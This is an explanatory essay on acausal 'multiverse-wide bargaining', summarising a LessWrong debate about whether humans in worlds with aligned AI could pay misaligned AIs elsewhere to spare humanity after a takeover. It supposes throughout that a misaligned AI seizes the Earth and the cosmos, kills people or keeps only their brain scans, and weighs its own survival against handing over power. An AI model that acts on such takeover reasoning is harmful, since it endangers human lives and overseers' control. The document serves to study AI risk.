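# How Large a Share Humans Would Get from Multiverse-Wide Bargaining

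## What multiverse-wide bargaining is and what a share of it means

Multiverse-wide bargaining is a hypothetical exchange between civilisations that can never meet or communicate, because they occupy different branches of quantum reality, regions of space too far apart for light to travel between them, or separate universes. Each side works out what the other wants and what it would do, and acts on that. Since 2007 a small number of writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether such an exchange could help humans who had lost control of their world to a machine. Humans who kept control elsewhere would do something the machine values, and the machine would leave its own humans alive in return. Most of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and much of it concerns how much the humans would get if the exchange works at all.

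A misaligned AI is one whose goals are not those its makers intended. If it is capable enough, it may take over the Earth, and then as much of the universe as it can reach before it meets aliens or the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which the expansion of space makes everything permanently unreachable. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have reason to use the Earth for raw material and as a site for its first factories. A lost world is one where a misaligned AI takes over, and a won world is one where humans keep control through an aligned AI.

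The survival price is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing the humans. The AI obviously gives up one planet, but Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, points out that it may lose more through delay, since having to build around a living population may make it start expanding later. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources, allowing also for alien civilisations that might get there first.

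### Worlds and their weights

A world where AI development went well can bargain with one where it went badly only if both exist, which could happen in several ways. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Blackshaw and Franklin note in an encyclopedia chapter that it is not a fringe view. If it is right, and if quantum events could have changed how AI turned out, then AI development went well in some branches and badly in others.

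Ordinary space alone may contain enough other civilisations for bargaining. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that a universe that is flat or open, and much the same everywhere, is infinite and so contains infinitely many civilisations. Some theories of cosmic inflation add a vast number of other universes. The most speculative suggestion, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that every mathematical structure exists, including universes with quite different laws. Many people in the debate don't accept this. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the comments under Matolcsi's post, finds the arguments for it unconvincing and wants to care only about the real world. Quantum branches are the easiest case for the proposal, because the two parties share a history up to the split and so know a great deal about each other.

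When there are infinitely many worlds, neither the won nor the lost ones are more numerous in any plain sense, so writers on the subject give each world or branch a weight, called its measure, instead of counting them. The measure of a quantum branch is the square of its amplitude, which physicists ordinarily interpret as the probability of that outcome. A fair quantum coin flip produces two branches, each with a measure of 1/2, and any particular sequence of ten flips has a measure of 1/1,024. Nobody has settled on the right weighting for infinite space, let alone for the set of all mathematical structures.

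Measure sets the rate of exchange in any bargain between worlds. An AI that wants paperclips to exist, wherever they are, values one planet's worth in a branch of measure 1/2 as much as 512 planets' worth in a branch of measure 1/1,024.

### Trade without contact

This sort of exchange is called acausal trade because neither side's act causes the other's. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* traces the concept to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Acausal trade extends this idea to partners who may have entirely different goals, and each partner needs only a reasonable probability that the other exists.

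Take a won world and a lost world of equal measure, each with a million planets. The trade runs as follows.

1. The humans in the won world, with a superintelligent AI to help them, work out which kinds of AI might have taken over in worlds like theirs. A paperclip maximiser is one of them.
2. They predict how it would treat its humans, and adopt a rule: turn ten planets into paperclips if it would spare the Earth, and none if it wouldn't.
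3. In the lost world, the paperclip maximiser thinks about the people who might have won, and concludes that they would follow this rule.
4. It compares its options. If it kills everyone it gets a million planets of paperclips. If it spares the Earth it gets 999,999 at home and ten in the other world. It spares the Earth.
5. The humans' prediction was correct, so they make the paperclips.

Neither party ever sees what it receives from the other. No court or reputation holds them to the deal, so keeping it depends on accurate prediction. If an AI were disposed to take the paperclips and kill its humans anyway, the humans on the other side of the deal would have predicted this and made no paperclips. Backing out at the last moment also fails if the other side can foresee it.

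That is a large proviso, because both parties have to be good at predicting each other and each must have something the other wants. They also need the right sort of decision theory. An agent that considers only the physical effects of its acts has no reason to trade, because sparing the Earth in one world causes no paperclips in another. Some versions also require the parties to be updateless, which means keeping to whatever policy looked best before they learned which world they were in. The AI must also want paperclips it can never observe. *Acausal trade* rejects the objection that nobody cares about things they can't interact with, arguing that people often care about strangers in distant countries and even the long dead. Whether an AI's goals would extend that far depends on the AI.

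### Why anyone would pay

In the example, the humans lose planets overall, because they give up ten in the won world and get one back in the lost world. This is a bad deal for anyone who thinks a planet is worth the same wherever it is and however many humans already have. It makes sense only for people who value the first planet in a world far more than the last few.

Economists call this diminishing marginal returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) illustrates it with a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Someone with linear returns, who values each extra dollar as much as the one before, takes the gamble because it pays $50 on average. Someone whose returns diminish fast enough takes the $40 instead. For example, if value is the square root of the amount, the certain $40 has a value of about 6.3, while the gamble has an average value of 5.

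The same square root makes the planet trade good for both sides, because they then value an additional planet differently. If the humans value each world by the square root of the number of planets that serve them there, they lose 0.005 units by giving up ten planets out of a million and gain a whole unit from their first planet in the lost world. Their gain is two hundred times their loss. The paperclip maximiser, whose goals are linear, ends up nine planets better off.

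It is unclear whether humans have diminishing returns to resources. Matolcsi reports being divided. One part thinks like a total utilitarian, wants as much good in the universe as possible, and has no interest in the deal. The other part doesn't want friends and their children to be killed and would gladly give up a few planets out of a universe. Matolcsi expects enough other people to feel the same that a small minority could provide all the planets needed. Soares, the main sceptic in the debate, guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. On that view, returns increase with size, so giving up resources is a mistake. The decision theorist Wei Dai raised another worry in the thread under Matolcsi's post. People today have sharply diminishing returns to money partly because they spend it as a means to other things and run out of good opportunities. Utilitarians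 of the far future, using resources directly for what they ultimately value, might not run out. Giving up a hundred-millionth of their resources would then be a real sacrifice to them, though it looks trivial now.

The weak spot seems to be the humans' side of the bargain, which rests on a guess about what their descendants will want, whereas the AI's side follows from simple arithmetic.

### From deterrence to payment

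The proposal began as more of a threat. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people should publicly promise to simulate rogue AIs once they had safely built a friendly one. A real rogue AI that read the promise could not be sure it wasn't one of the simulated copies. Nelson would switch off any copy that moved to destroy humanity and let any copy that relented finish its work. The AI in his example wanted only to complete a long calculation, so satisfying it would take few resources.

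Nelson's blog acknowledged that an AI with linear goals is harder to bargain with. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) describes an AI whose utility is linear in the share of the cosmos it controls, and for which even a small change in behaviour means a significant minimum loss. Humans might then be unwilling to offer enough, making cooperation impossible. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly mentioned the general idea as "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave as its simulators would like.

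Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against hopes of this kind in a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He argued that an AI that is good at cooperating with distant agents does so when it gets more of what it wants that way, not out of goodwill, and that humans can't get half the universe from it by promising to give back part of that half. When a commenter asked about nearby quantum branches where alignment had succeeded, Soares conceded, grudgingly by Matolcsi's account, that trade with those branches might work.

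Matolcsi's post of 29 September 2024 continued the argument from that exchange. In its scheme, a won civilisation runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI, convincing enough that an AI that has just taken over can't tell them from reality. The AI earns ten planets in the real universe if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans unharmed, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. An AI that doesn't comply can expect at best a server to run on.

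Matolcsi also suggests a rough scale of rewards. The AI would lose some of the ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover. It would get two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept their uploaded minds running. It could get another ten for improvements to the Earth that the inhabitants didn't object to. Matolcsi admits that all the numbers are made up. The scheme avoids punishment, partly on moral grounds and partly because an AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

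Unlike plain acausal trade, the simulation version requires the AI to be unsure whether its world is real. In the paperclip example above, the AI can know that it is. If the AI is simulated, sparing the humans causes it to be rewarded, so even an AI that cares only about the consequences of its own acts has a reason to comply.

Running more simulations gives humans no extra leverage over an AI that maximises expected paperclips. Suppose that won and lost worlds have equal measure, and that the humans in each won world run *k* simulations and give the AI *P* planets in each. The AI puts odds of *k* to 1 on being simulated, so it expects more paperclips from sparing the Earth if *k* × *P* is greater than the one planet it stands to lose. *k* × *P* is also the total number of planets the humans give up. A thousand simulations at a hundredth of a planet each therefore give the AI the same incentive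 as one simulation at ten planets, and the humans give up ten planets either way.

Soares made this objection in the comments on Matolcsi's post, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the simulations mostly a distraction from the underlying trade. Matolcsi agreed that this holds for ideal expected-utility maximisers, but thought that the first AI to take over might not be one, and that the winners might need simulations anyway to predict what the losers' AIs would do. That is a fair reason to run simulations, but they don't reduce how much the winners must give up to save the Earth. Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that people in luckier worlds are simply giving up resources to help people in unluckier ones.

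### Three quantities called a share

In the same thread, Soares restated the deal as one in which the surviving humans offer a larger fraction of their universe in exchange for a smaller fraction of the AI's, at a ratio that depends on how much measure each side has. People in the debate have had at least three different wholes in mind when talking about fractions.

One meaning of "share" is the fraction of a single lost world that the AI leaves to its humans. Most people who ask whether an AI takeover would kill them want to know about this share, and the amounts under discussion are tiny. Soares's strongest arguments are about humans getting half the universe, and Matolcsi accepts them because the scheme asks for only one planet. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the thread that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing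 people. What the AI gives up to keep humans alive can be much larger than what the humans receive. An AI that delays its expansion for a year may lose whole galaxies, and its humans still have only the Earth.

"Share" can also mean the fraction of all resources, across won and lost worlds together and weighted by measure, that goes to human values. Trade can lower this fraction while raising humans' share of the lost worlds. In the paperclip example, humans start with none of the lost world and end with a millionth of it, but their share of the planets across both worlds falls from 50 per cent to 49.99955 per cent. For someone who cares about the total, the trade is a small loss, even though it lets humans survive in the lost world. Matolcsi grants that, for those who want to fill the universe with good things, keeping the Earth and losing everything else would still be a huge tragedy.

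The remaining sense assumes a more ambitious bargain, in which very many civilisations agree to promote a compromise objective, a weighted sum of their goals. The human share is the weight on human values in that sum, and it might be very small. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* draws on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that one's own choice is evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere will choose. The commenter concludes that one's own values should guide one's actions only to a very minor degree, as one sample among countless others. The size of the human share depends on how votes are allocated. Bostrom lists some conceivable rules, among them one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations, and warns against insisting on whichever seems fairest to us.

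A value system's weight in a compromise can also differ from the share of planets it gets. Suppose human values have a weight of 1 per cent and paperclips 99 per cent, and every planet serves either purpose equally well. If both values are linear in planets, the compromise is best served by turning every planet into paperclips, and humans get nothing. If both instead have logarithmic returns, which diminish steeply, humans get exactly 1 per cent of the planets.

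## How the success rate of alignment limits what humans can buy

Humans who kept control of their AI can bargain only with the resources in their own worlds. Saving humans in worlds where they lost control takes a small share of those resources if successful worlds are common, and is impossible if they are too rare. The success rate, written *p*, is the fraction of the relevant worlds, weighted by measure, in which alignment succeeds. Estimates of *p* differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree about which worlds are relevant, but the same arithmetic applies to any value.

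### The acceptance condition

Suppose that every misaligned AI wants paperclips and values each one as much as the last, and that every world has the same amount of resources. In each won world the humans spend a fraction *y* of their resources on paperclips. In each lost world the AI gives up a fraction *c*, the survival price, by keeping its humans alive. Across all worlds the AI gains *p* × *y* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it accepts the deal if

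*p* × *y* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *c*

Humans must therefore give up at least *c* × (1 − *p*)/*p* in a won world. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the exchange rate between won and lost worlds. If the success rate is 10 per cent, it is nine, so humans must give up at least nine planets in a won world for each planet's worth of resources the AI gives up in a lost one. The commenter avturchin, who guessed that *p* was about 10 per cent, give or take a factor of ten, rounded this to ten planets of paperclips for each planet with humans on it.

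The largest fraction of a lost world that humans could buy is *p*/(1 − *p*), which would take everything they have (*y* = 1). This ceiling is one ninth at a success rate of 10 per cent and about a millionth at a success rate of one in a million. If humans win at least half the worlds, they could in principle buy the whole of every lost one.

Soares stated nearly the same condition in the comments under Matolcsi's post. If humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and spends 1/*Y* of its universe on the AI's goals, the AI gains from the offer if 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than it loses by preserving the humans. The two conditions agree when *p* is small, because 1 − *p* is then very close to 1. Greenblatt replied with an example in which friendly civilisations hold 1 per cent of the multiverse and spend a millionth of their share on rescues, which is worth a hundred-millionth of a universe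 to the AIs.

The ceiling limits the resources humans can get, not how many Earths can survive. The commenter TsviBT at first reasoned that if humans end up with 10 per cent of the resources, they can bargain for at most 10 per cent of the other Earths, but withdrew this after Matolcsi replied. At a 10 per cent success rate, the ceiling is one ninth of a universe, which is many times the resources needed to spare an Earth, so the humans in every lost world could live.

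The condition also assumes that the AI is certain the winners would make the paperclips. If it thinks there is only a probability *r* that they would, it values their offer at *r* × *p* × *y*, and they have to offer 1/*r* times as much. avturchin suggested that a young AI with no idea whether they would keep their word might put the odds at even, which doubles what they have to offer. Greenblatt's worked example has a much bigger margin. In a deal between two universes of equal measure, the AI gives up less than a 100-millionth of its own universe and receives a millionth of the other. If every deal needed a hundredfold margin, the ceiling would be a hundred times lower. Greenblatt chose generous terms to avoid an argument about whether they were enough, and thought humans could probably give much less.

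### What it costs an AI to spare its humans

Counting only the loss of material, an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving humans the Earth. Soares's figures imply about 2^75 stars in the reachable universe, or roughly 4 × 10^22. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that gave up that light forever would lose about one part in 10^32 of its resources.

Delay would lose the AI far more. Ord estimates the loss at one part in 5 billion for each year of waiting, or about three galaxies. Matolcsi's looser limit, one in 100 million, depends on how far away the nearest expanding aliens are. Matolcsi argues that if such civilisations were typically less than 100 million light years apart, one of them would already have conquered the Earth. Since none has, a year's head start can't gain them much of the space in between. If aliens really are that close on every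 side, the figure is too low by about a factor of three, which hardly matters here. With both parties expanding at nearly the speed of light, each frontier would end up half a light year nearer to us out of 50 million, and because volume depends on the cube of distance, the AI would lose about three parts in 100 million.

It is much less clear that the delay would be a year. Matolcsi would be surprised if it were longer, and gives two reasons why sparing humans might slow the AI down only a little. The AI could build its first factories on Mars or elsewhere off the Earth. It might also want to think for a good while before launching probes that it could lose control of, in which case sparing humans would not delay the launch. On Ord's figure, a one-month delay would lose the AI only one part in 60 billion of the resources within its reach.

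Greenblatt puts the payment needed to keep an AI that already has nearly complete control from killing people between one in a billion and one in 10 million. He expects the payment to be much larger if humans also want the AI to change how it takes over, or if several AIs are competing so hard that any delay is ruinous. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) describes the second case as an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate, in which any AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. An impatient AI, which values paperclips now far above paperclips later, would also lose a lot by delaying. But as Redwood Research points out, such an AI has less reason to take over and is more likely to accept a deal from humans.

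Habryka rejected the whole range as too low. In the same comments, Habryka argued that an AI would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future if it couldn't turn its home planet into the ideal launching base, and that somebody could build a rival AI during a year it spent working around people. Matolcsi had already granted that a takeover might be very violent until the AI was secure, but saw no reason why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step.

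They seem to be talking about different stages. Once an AI is safe from rivals, the astronomical figures are a reasonable guide to what it loses by waiting. Before that, it is risking everything it hopes to gain. If sparing people raised its chance of defeat by even 1 per cent, it would need about 1 per cent of a world in compensation, a million times Matolcsi's figure. If alignment succeeded 10 per cent of the time, humans would then have to give up 9 per cent of every world they won. Greenblatt adds that the AI loses most by sparing people early on, when it may not yet be able to predict distant humans well enough to trade with them at all.

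The form of survival that takes the fewest resources avoids this problem. An AI could scan people's brains, kill the people, and let someone run the scans later. Greenblatt guesses that running the scans would take far less than 10^−25 of a universe, and that most of the resources would go to saving the people in the first place. Greenblatt notes that people obviously don't want this.

| Fraction of a lost world | What it pays for |
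|---|---|
| About 10^−32 | The sunlight that falls on the Earth |
| Far below 10^−25 | Running stored minds at some later date |
| About 3 × 10^−23 | One star |
| 2 × 10^−10 | A year's delay by Ord's figure, or about three galaxies |
| 10^−9 to 10^−7 | Sparing a living population once the AI is in control (Greenblatt's range) |
| More than 10^−7, with no firm upper limit | A less deadly takeover |

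Matolcsi estimates that the AI gives up about 10^−8 of its world by allowing bare survival, in which humans live and get almost nothing else. The humans receive about 10^−32 of that world.

A better deal than bare survival therefore need not take many more resources. Greenblatt thinks it is quite feasible to get humans eventual control of the solar system, since most of the resources would go towards preventing an early slaughter. If survival takes one part in 100 million of all resources, adding three galaxies would increase the total by only 2 per cent. But people may not offer the extra, because those who like this trade mostly want to save lives.

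### The payment at different success rates

Matolcsi illustrates such small fractions by imagining that the eight billion people now alive each own an equal part of the reachable universe. Eighty of them would then own a 100-millionth of it. The table uses this fraction as the amount needed to buy survival and shows the least that humans in each won world would have to give up, along with how many people would have to give up everything they owned.

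| Success rate | Least payment from each won world | Owners needed, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 in 100 million | 720 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in a million | About 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 per cent | 80 million |
| 1 in 100 million | Everything | All of them |

The share of their universe that the winners would have to give up stays small over a wide range of success rates. If the success rate fell from one half to one hundredth, a small town could still provide that share. At one in a million, the winners would have to give up 1 per cent of their universe. That is more than a few enthusiasts could provide by themselves, though it is less than the share of national income that many governments spend on defence. At one in 100 million, the winners would have to turn their whole universe into paperclips, and it is hard to imagine anyone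 doing so.

Below that point the humans don't have enough to save everyone, but they can still save some by asking each AI to spare its humans only if a quantum coin lands a certain way. If the chance of sparing them is *q*, the AI expects to lose *q* × *c* instead of *c*, and the most the winners can buy is *q* = *p*/((1 − *p*) × *c*). At a success rate of one in a billion, spending everything would save the humans in 10 per cent of the lost worlds. Soares imagines an AI using such coins to give humanity an epilogue in so few branches that it would feel no more relevant to people's expectations than the thought of waking up in a rescue simulation after a car crash.

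The payments in the table are proportional to the price. At Ord's price of one in 5 billion for a year's delay, every payment is fifty times smaller, and the winners run out of resources only when the success rate falls to about one in 5 billion. For stored minds, that limit is below 10^−25. Whether humans could afford the trade may therefore depend on what kind of survival they are buying.

### What trade does to the total

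Before any trade, humans control all of the won worlds and none of the lost ones, so their share of all resources is *p*. Suppose they give up a fraction *y* of each won world and get a fraction *z* of each lost one. Their total becomes *p* × (1 − *y*) + (1 − *p*) × *z*. If the AI just breaks even, *p* × *y* equals (1 − *p*) × *z*, so these terms cancel and the total is still *p*. The trade moves human resources from won worlds to lost ones without adding any. If humans give up more than the AI needs to break even, as in the earlier example of ten planets for one, their total goes down.

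Within that fixed total, humans may care a lot about how evenly they spread their resources. If people value each world by the square root of their share of it, they gain from moving resources at break-even terms until they have the same share everywhere. Because their total is *p*, that share is also *p*. At a success rate of 10 per cent, they would give away nine tenths of each won world and receive a tenth of each lost one. The same holds for any pattern of diminishing returns that is the same in every world. People who only want to keep their friends alive would trade much less, and people who value each planet equally would not trade at all.

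The calculation assumes that humans receive whatever the AI gives up, which is not true when the AI's loss comes mostly from delay. Galaxies that move beyond the horizon while the AI waits go to nobody, or perhaps to aliens. The humans who succeed at alignment still have to make up the AI's loss, so the human total falls by nearly (1 − *p*) × *c*. With a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of one in 100 million, that is nine billionths of all resources.

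### Running more simulations

Running more simulations in Matolcsi's scheme does not get around a low success rate. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that winners who find out they were very lucky can make up for this by running more simulations, so that an AI in a lost world still thinks it is probably simulated. But the acceptance condition has no term for the number of simulations, because only the total payment matters to an AI that maximises paperclips.

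Soares illustrated the point with an extreme case in which humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there, so that simulated copies outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. The AI can still work out that it makes more paperclips by seizing the universe in front of it, even if the survivors offer it everything they have. Soares had misread the proposal as requiring the AI to give up the whole universe. When Greenblatt pointed out that humans were asking for a single planet, Soares withdrew the conclusion but stood by the claim that counting simulations achieves nothing.

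The acceptance condition supports Soares's position. At a success rate of one in a billion and a price of one in 100 million, the survivors have a tenth of what they need, no matter how many simulations they run. At Ord's price, a fifth of their universe would be enough.

The commenter Lucius Bushnaq added that an AI that had taken over could also run simulations of young AIs, in which those that ignored humans came to no harm. Suppose the success rate is one in a million and humans run a trillion simulations in each world where alignment succeeds. Because the AIs would control nearly all the worlds, they would need to run only about 100 million simulations in each of theirs for a young AI to be 99 per cent sure that it could safely ignore the humans. To outdo them, humans would have to spend on the order of *c*/*p*, which for small *p* is the same amount that the acceptance condition gives.

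Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would take place, because a sensible AI would do whatever led to the most paperclips overall. Its choice should depend on its chance of winning and how much humans would give it when they win. Bushnaq compared the result to a fight over a pie. If both sides know that Alice would beat Bob with probability 1 − *p*, they may settle, with Alice taking nearly all the pie and Bob a slice of about size *p*. Humans are in Bob's position, and simulating Alice doesn't make their slice bigger. Bushnaq wrote that if a slice that size is enough for one more year of human life instead of a billion, humans get only the year.

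Matolcsi accepted that the share would be of order *p* and wanted only to trade part of it to save others. Greenblatt agreed that the share didn't need to be large. Bushnaq is right about what limits the share, and Matolcsi and Greenblatt are right that a very small share can keep people alive.

The number of simulations could matter to an AI with different goals, such as one that cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies of it have them. Soares argues that such an AI would notice that humans had created the copies only to influence it, and that a sane reasoner treats this as a threat and ignores it. Greenblatt thought humans could probably still reach a deal with AIs that were happy to be simulated as long as they got at least a millionth of the universe.

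Humans could get more from an AI that mainly wants to survive or to finish some limited task. Matolcsi proposes a stricter test for such AIs. A simulated AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humans, keeping some protection for itself, is certain to survive. One that spares the humans but keeps power has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and one that harms them needlessly has at most a 25 per cent chance. Suppose that in the real world, handing over power carries a 5 per cent risk of destruction for the AI, and sparing the humans while keeping power carries none. Handing over power is then the safer choice if the AI thinks it has at least a one in eleven chance of being simulated. At an alignment success rate of one in a million, the winners could create those odds with roughly 100,000 simulations per won world. With this kind of AI, running more simulations does get humans more,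 and they could end up with nearly all of a lost world, far above the ceiling for an AI with linear goals.

Greenblatt objected that anyone else could manipulate such an AI in the same way, and this competition would force humans to offer more for what it controls. Matolcsi agreed that this made the plan less likely to work.

Matolcsi also suggests simulating worlds with a much smaller reachable universe, so that an AI in a lost world suspects the real universe outside is vastly bigger than its own. If won worlds really had ten times the resources of lost ones, the ceiling would be ten times higher. But making an AI believe this doesn't give humans more resources to trade, and Greenblatt expected the trick to matter only for AIs with a poor decision theory.

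### Trade as a multiplier

Habryka described trade between worlds as a potential multiplier on success at alignment. Humans in worlds where alignment succeeds can use part of their resources to help humans in worlds where it fails, but trade doesn't increase the fraction of the multiverse that humans already had. The prospect of trade should therefore not make anyone pessimistic about alignment more hopeful, and the best way to prepare for it is to succeed at alignment in as many worlds as possible.

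For total resources this is correct, and even a little generous, since the multiplier is at most one. For the number of worlds with living humans, the multiplier can be enormous. If alignment succeeds in one in 10 billion worlds, and saving a lost world takes one 100-millionth of a world's resources, humans who spent everything could save 1 per cent of the lost worlds, about 100 million times as many as they had won. Doubling the success rate would double the number saved. If the success rate is zero, no humans have resources to trade, so they can't save any worlds.

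Above a success rate of one in 100 million, the winners have enough resources to save everyone, so raising the rate from 1 to 2 per cent saves no additional Earths from extinction. It does double the resources that humans control, which halves the share the winners need to use to save everyone. Habryka's claim that trade leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged still holds, in that a higher success rate is never worse, but the increase matters much less to someone who cares only about whether people live. Greenblatt concludes that people with ordinary moral views should worry somewhat less about an AI takeover because of these arguments, but still thinks there is a high chance that a takeover would kill huge numbers of people.

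Habryka also questioned whether the trade is the best use of the winners' resources. If they want more people to have the experience of surviving, they could simulate early Earths, or rebuild one as a reserve, without giving an AI anything. Habryka pointed out that the same method would let anyone win any argument about the future by promising to simulate enough worlds in which they were right. Greenblatt replied that the trade can save lives in the original world, which is what most people probably care about. A copy of the Earth in a won world would take about a planet's worth of resources, whereas a rescue would take nine parts in 100 million of a universe if alignment succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so the winners would have to care very much about saving the original people rather than making copies.

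## Which success rate counts

The success rate in the acceptance condition is a fraction of worlds, whereas people who say how likely alignment is to succeed usually mean how confident they are. Soares drew this distinction in a comment quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance needn't think that it will succeed in 20 per cent of the branches starting from today. Soares guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that so many causes favour the same result that ordinary luck wouldn't change it.

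### Confidence and frequency

For example, someone who hasn't worked out the trillionth digit of pi should assign a 50% probability to its being odd, even though it is the same digit in every branch.

Alignment could be like that. Soares imagines someone who gives success even odds because they can't tell whether civilisation can bumble its way to an aligned AI or is nowhere near capable of it. Nearly every branch succeeds in the first case and nearly none in the second, so even odds don't mean that half the branches succeed. Soares mentions similar unknowns, such as how readily the public responds to argument and how sensibly governments react when opinion shifts.

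The difference matters greatly for trade. If exactly one branch in five succeeds, the winners can save everyone with four parts in 100 million of their resources, using Matolcsi's figure of one part in 100 million for a year's delay. But a forecaster could also reach 20 per cent by giving a one-in-five chance that 99 per cent of branches succeed and a four-in-five chance that only one in a billion does. If the forecaster's own world loses, the chance that 99 per cent succeed falls to about one in 400. If only one in a billion succeeds, the winners have a tenth of the resources they need to save everyone. The 20 per cent could still count in a deal made before anyone knew which case was real, which is the idea behind an insurance pool.

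### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares also illustrated how quickly the winners' buying power could vanish. Suppose humanity needs several quantum coincidences to win, each with even odds. Each one halves the measure of the branches where all of them happen, so if humanity needs 75, the fraction left is 2^−75, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. The reachable universe has roughly that many stars, so survivors who gave up everything they owned would struggle to buy one star for each lost world.

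| Even-odds coincidences needed | Fraction of branches that succeed | What survivors could buy in each lost world by spending everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | A thousandth of a universe |
| 27 | About 1 in 130 million | Slightly less than a year's delay at Matolcsi's price |
| 33 | About 1 in 9 billion | Less than a year's delay at Ord's price |
| 75 | About 1 in 4 × 10^22 | One star |
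| 107 | About 1 in 10^32 | Less than the sunlight that falls on the Earth |

People who want to go on living on the Earth therefore need a success rate closer to 2^−27 than to 2^−75. A rate trillions of times higher than 2^−75 could still be too low to make up for a year's delay.

Matolcsi at first took 2^−75 as Soares's estimate of humanity's chances and called it far too low. Soares explained that the number was only the point at which a whole universe can't buy a star, and that he hadn't reached it by estimating how many branches survive. Some of the confusion came from his argument that if people are to be saved by versions of themselves, the branches must have split near the "last minute". Matolcsi read this as the final sixty seconds, but Soares had chosen the idiom because it could refer to almost any timescale.

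Soares does guess, though, that the surviving fraction is far below 2^−75 among branches with the same people in them, by those people's own idea of who counts as the same. In the extreme case, someone has already seen the sky darken and heard self-replicating factories approaching, and almost no coincidence could help by then.

The reasoning starts with a population that isn't close to solving the problem. If only the random motion of particles around them changed, those same people would succeed only if chance supplied most of the knowledge they lack. As a rough rule, Soares suggests that the number of coin flips needed is about the number of bits it would take to specify a friendly AI, given what the people already know. Soares also thinks people are strict about who counts as themselves. A friend of Soares once tossed a quantum coin to decide who got a treat, lost, and was sad that a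 different person would get to eat it.

### Births, illnesses and careers

Matolcsi thought the world was much too chaotic, even over five years, for success to be so unlikely. A war over Taiwan might halt chip production, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for genetic enhancement and allow it there. With so many ways for events to change the outcome, he could more easily understand a 2^−75 chance of failure than a 2^−75 chance of success, which seemed absurd to him.

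Over longer periods, chance also changes who is alive. Quantum fluctuations can affect which child a couple conceives, so branches that split fifty years ago contain different people, including different alignment researchers. Soares accepted this, and thought the claim about 75 flips was much more likely to hold over years than over decades, because over decades chance can "reroll the population dice".

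Matolcsi then applied the argument to Soares's career. If fluctuations over the last fifty years could change the chance of success by no more than 2^−75, and Soares's birth depended on such fluctuations, then a lifetime of safety work could hardly change it by more than that. On that reasoning, Soares would do more good by buying malaria bednets.

Matolcsi applied the same test to a single year. Just by avoiding illness and accidents, Soares should be able to work at least a hundredth of a year longer in a lucky branch than in an ordinary one. If almost no branches succeed, even among the lucky ones, that extra work can't add much to the chance of success. Matolcsi calculated that a full year of Soares's work would then reduce the risk by at most 2^−62, or roughly one in five quintillion. That might still be worthwhile with the whole future at stake, but if the starting number had been 2^−100,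 Matolcsi would recommend working on malaria instead.

Greenblatt made the argument more concrete.

1. Suppose that a takeover would be at least one in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never existed. Anyone who thought the effect was much smaller would probably choose other work.
2. About 35 years ago, roughly one coin flip's worth of quantum luck could have decided whether someone equally useful was born.
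3. One flip can therefore change the chance of success by about one in 10 billion, and 75 flips can presumably do more.
4. Over ten years, luck can't create a new researcher, but ten flips might spare Soares a week of illness. In a career of twenty years, a week is worth about a thousandth as much, or one in 10 trillion.

Ten lucky flips happen in only about one branch in 1,000, so the last figure should be nearer one in 10 quadrillion. That is still millions of times higher than 2^−75. Greenblatt was sure that luck could help more efficiently in other ways.

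These figures alone are not enough to make the trade work. Greenblatt acknowledged that a survival rate of one branch in 10 billion is "rough" for bargaining, and Matolcsi said much the same of one in a billion.

Soares didn't think that low branch frequencies made safety work pointless. A person in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether that universe would live or die would have no reason to give up just because the outcome was already fixed. Soares also pointed out that safety work is worth doing because of the worlds where it could still make a difference, which need not be the worlds where humanity loses.

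This seems to answer most of the objection. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance that the outcome is still open and a 90 per cent chance that success happens in only 2^−100 of branches. The researcher has an excellent reason to work on the problem, but if the world is lost, it was probably one where success was that rare. Matolcsi and Greenblatt have a good argument against believing that the success rate is tiny in every case one considers possible, but not against believing that it is tiny given that we fail. Greenblatt noticed this difficulty and called the calculation messy because it averages over worlds where Soares is very helpful and worlds where he isn't.

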